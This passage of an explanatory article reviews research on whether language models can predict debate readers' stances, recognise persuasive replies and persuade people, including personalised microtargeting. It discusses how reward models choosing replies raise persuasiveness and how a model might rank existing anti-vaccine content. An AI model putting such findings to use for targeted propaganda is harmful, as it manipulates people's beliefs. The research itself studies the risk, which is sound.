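With no information about the reader, the models' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding demographics raised it by 5.5 points on average, and adding earlier stances raised it by less than two more. The pattern was similar in political debates, where the average model scored 57.5% with demographics and 58.5% with both. The small gain from earlier stances agrees with the 2024 study, which found that adding readers' stances on the big issues to demographic details changed little. On religion, where beliefs are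 closely tied to identity, the majority vote reached 72.1% with both kinds of information.

Most of the gap between these higher scores and GPT-4's 42.82% could come from the number of possible answers. Suppose a quarter of the PoliIssues voters were undecided and a model always picked a side. If it was correct for 58% of the other voters, the average accuracy on political topics with demographics alone, it would score 0.75 × 58 = 43.5% on the three-way question.

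Majority voting is a cleaner test of combining models than stacking, because it doesn't use the correct answers. It beat the average model in all four conditions. But it never beat Phi-4, the best single model, and with both kinds of information Qwen3 also scored higher than the vote, at 62.4%. Combining models seems to be a good way to avoid relying on a poor one. Someone who already knows which model is best may gain nothing from adding weaker ones with equal votes, and any gain would be smaller if the models made the same errors.

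Malone and colleagues had no human guesses to compare with, so their study can't show whether newer models are better than people at this task. They also tested only fairly small models. No one appears to have published a rerun of PoliProp or PoliIssues with models from 2025 or 2026. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* and *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* use the same records, but neither has a model predict what a reader thought, so it is unknown how well the strongest current models would do on the original questions.

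## From predicting stances to persuading people

Rescala and colleagues wanted their scores to serve as an early warning. They argue that a model would be well suited to personalised propaganda if it could predict what people think before and after a debate and which debater they find better. It could then choose or write the messages that would work best on each group.

This argument assumes that a model which predicts someone's stance after a debate has identified what persuades that person, and that the model can use this information to write text that changes minds.

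### Stance and stance change

The after question is about a reader's stance after a debate, which their earlier stance may largely predict. Suppose 100 people read a debate and 10 change their stance. A program that copies everyone's earlier stance scores 90% without using the text of the debate, but it identifies none of the 10 people who were persuaded.

Suppose a second program correctly predicts the new stance of six of those ten people but wrongly predicts a change for 12 of the other 90. It scores only 84%, but unlike the first program, it would help a propagandist.

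GPT-4 was not given the voters' earlier stances, so it could only infer them from the profiles. Its accuracy was 1.6 points higher with the debate text than without it, or about 12 of the 751 votes. Mistral gained 0.9 points, Llama 2 lost 0.3 and GPT-3.5 lost 2.8. The prompts and the correct answers also differed between the two questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the text. Still, there is little sign that the arguments helped the models. The debate.org records include each voter's stance before and after the debate, so the researchers could have measured accuracy separately for voters who changed their stance.

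In 2018, Durmus and Cardie isolated voters who had changed their stance in debates about religion. They chose debates between people of different religious views, such as an atheist and a Christian, and kept only voters who shared one of those two views. They then trained a logistic regression to predict which debater had won each voter over.

Always choosing the side that persuaded more voters was right 56.10% of the time. Using only which debater shared the voter's religious views was right 65.37% of the time. Two features of the language, personal pronouns and the positive or negative connotations of the words, gave the same accuracy with no information about the voter. Combining shared religious views with connotations gave the best result, 66.42%.

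In the political debates, where Durmus and Cardie included voters who had not changed their stance, shared ideology predicted votes far better than language did. In the religious debates, where they included only voters who had changed, the two did equally well. The topics and the definition of winning also differ, so the choice of voters may not be the only cause. But the contrast suggests that accuracy across all voters mostly reflects knowledge of their loyalties, and that the text matters more for people who can be persuaded. The regression also had an easier task than a propagandist would, because every voter in its data had changed stance and it only had to predict in whose favour.

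### Recognising replies that changed a mind

Newer models also struggle to recognise successful persuasion. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum Change My View. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. A reply counted as successful only if it had done so on its own, without further discussion. The models saw one reply at a time, played the part of the poster, and decided whether the reply had changed their view.

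Agreement with the real posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for the much newer GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement is 50% regardless of how a model tends to answer. These kappas therefore correspond to accuracies of about 54% and 59%. Labruna and colleagues found similar accuracies on the same forum.

Part of the shortfall comes from how the replies were labeled, because a reply counted as a failure even if the poster changed their mind later in the same exchange. But the models' mistakes were also partly systematic, since the models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. If newer models share their mistakes in this way, combining them would help less than it might have with the four models of 2024, which often disagreed.

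Chen and colleagues used regressions to compare what influenced people and models. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both. Replies that used different words from the original post persuaded people more often, while replies closer to the post's wording worked better on models. The researchers treat different wording as a sign of new content. Confident wording helped with people but made no clear difference with models.

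Some of the other reported differences are less well supported. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 41.67% of the posters, while the models judged only 24.34% of these replies persuasive, but they made up just 1% of the data, or about 60 replies. The abstract lists formatting, such as bullet points, as something models favour more than people do, but its estimated effect was almost the same for both, and the effect on people only just missed statistical significance.

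The models' answers also depended on the role they were given. All eight were more likely to answer that a reply had failed when they predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer than when they played the poster. Playing the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted a reply in 37.6% of cases and wrongly rejected one in 8.0%. As an observer, it wrongly predicted success in 8.6% of cases and failure in 38.2%. Its total error rate hardly changed, but a propagandist would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two roles about how easily people can be persuaded.

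The models received the post itself but no profile of the poster. The experiment tests whether models can recognise a persuasive reply, but not whether knowing the poster's age or politics would have helped.

### Why averages are easier to predict

GPT-4 did much better at predicting how a message affects people on average. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected survey experiments that had measured how different texts changed Americans' answers. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would answer after reading each text. They took the difference in average simulated answers between texts as GPT-4's prediction of the effect.

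In this working paper, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. It was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The later version in *Nature*, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, covers 70 experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It describes GPT-4's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts, whereas the working paper described it as "equaling or surpassing" human forecasters. Pooled forecasts are a harder standard than the single crowdworker's guess used in the 2024 study.

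GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. The correlation could still be high because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. It was lower in a second set of 15 megastudies, large experiments that each test many interventions at once, though it was comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts. The megastudies are probably the better guide to the risk of propaganda, because choosing the best of many messages with the same aim is closer to what a propagandist would do.

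The same model can predict averages well and individuals badly because individual reactions vary for many reasons that aren't in any short profile. Most of this variation cancels out in a large group. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by an average of 3 points on a 100-point scale, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average for n people is 20/√n, or about 0.6 points for 1,000 people. The effect measured in an experiment of that size will usually be close to 3 points, so a forecaster who knows the true average will look very accurate.

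The same forecaster would do badly with individuals, even with perfect knowledge of the average effect. If the changes follow a bell curve, only about 56% of people move towards the message, so predicting that each person will do so would be right only that often.

A propagandist with a large audience may need to know only a message's average effect. The researchers tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. As Bickley points out, a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages could still help someone pick the most harmful ones from an existing set. Rescala and colleagues feared this use, among others, and it doesn't require predicting how any individual will react.

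### From predicting to producing

In the first version of their paper, Rescala and colleagues acknowledged that recognising a persuasive message is not equivalent to writing one. They argued that their test was still informative because generation is easier than detection for language models, citing *The Generative AI Paradox*, a 2023 paper by Peter West and colleagues.

If this holds for persuasion, a model that recognises convincing arguments can probably write them too, so a high score would be a reason for concern. But a low score would not be reassuring, because a model that fails to recognise convincing arguments might still be able to write them.

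GPT-4's results fit this pattern. It was at most slightly better than crowdworkers at guessing stances, but it was at least as persuasive as people in live debates. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5 before and after arguing an assigned side for about ten minutes. In the personalised conditions, their opponent was given their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

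With these details, GPT-4 raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81.2%, compared with debates between two people who didn't have them (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that GPT-4 would be more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, leaving out cases where they were equally persuasive. Without the details, GPT-4's estimated advantage was 21.9% (interval −16.2% to 77.3%), so there may have been none. Human opponents who received the details did no better than those who didn't.

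These figures measure relative success, and participants often moved away from their opponent's position. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, they tended to become more convinced of the side they had been told to argue. Some of GPT-4's advantage therefore came from participants not hardening their views in this way.

Salvi and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could persuade people, but they did not test whether it could predict which participants would change their minds, so they could not show that prediction was the reason. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the connection more directly in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement with that position on a 100-point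 scale and compared it with agreement among people who had no such conversation.

They also trained a reward model, which scores possible replies, to predict how much people's beliefs would change at each turn of a conversation. The persuading model wrote several possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score.

For two open Llama models, choosing replies this way added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3, an increase of about a third. For the leading commercial models, it added only 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' possible replies may have been more alike, so choosing among them made less difference.

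This is good evidence that predicting persuasion can help produce it. But the reward model learned from tens of thousands of conversations in which researchers measured belief change, while GPT-4 in the 2024 study was given no examples. So the result doesn't show that a model with GPT-4's score on the after question could do the same.

Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence produced a gain similar to the one from prediction, making them 2.29 points more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

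### How much tailoring adds

The fear of microtargeting depends on the further claim that a model persuades better when it has information about the person it is addressing. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal details than without them (P = 0.04), but this result came from a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) put the gain in odds from personalisation at 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% and P = 0.07. Their main finding, that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents, still stands, but they now advise caution in attributing that advantage to personalisation rather than to GPT-4's general ability to persuade.

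The much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the effect of personalisation more precisely. They tested several methods. In one, the model received the person's starting opinion and their own explanation of it. In another, a reward model used this information, along with demographic and political details, to choose replies. Its task was similar to predicting a person's stance after reading a debate, as in the 2024 study, but the reward model had been trained for it. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no single method added more than one point.

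Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from tailoring arguments to individuals. In two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school education with 1,819, GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one written for their traits and beliefs. Two other groups had six-turn conversations with GPT-4. It argued directly with one group and used motivational interviewing, a method that draws out people's own reasons for changing, with the other.

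The generic message, the tailored message and the direct argument had similar effects, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest. The researchers had expected motivational interviewing to be the strongest and the generic message the weakest. Attitudes generally moved by about 2.5 to 4 points.

These results are compatible with those of the other two studies. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 to 2 points between messages, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43. The wide interval in the corrected debate study includes both a negligible gain and a large one. Hackenburg and colleagues found a small benefit, and theirs was the only one of the three studies large enough to measure it.

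We should also expect a small benefit if models cannot predict individual reactions well. Suppose message A moves every reader by 8 points, while message B moves half of them by 9 and the other half by 7. Sending everyone A gives an average of 8. Sending each reader the message that works better on them gives 8.5. If the model correctly predicts which half a reader belongs to only 60% of the time, the average is 8.1, and most of the possible gain is lost. Tailoring works only if people respond differently to the same message and the model can predict who will respond to what.

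Other kinds of personal information may work better. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT match messages to readers' psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones. By contrast, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, describe an experiment in which matching political messages to demographics made them no more persuasive. They still expected stronger models or different methods to show a benefit.

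Rescala and colleagues also thought models might recognise persuasive arguments better if they knew a reader's personality. But they noted that narrower groups are harder and more expensive to reach, so better predictions would not necessarily make targeting worth the cost.
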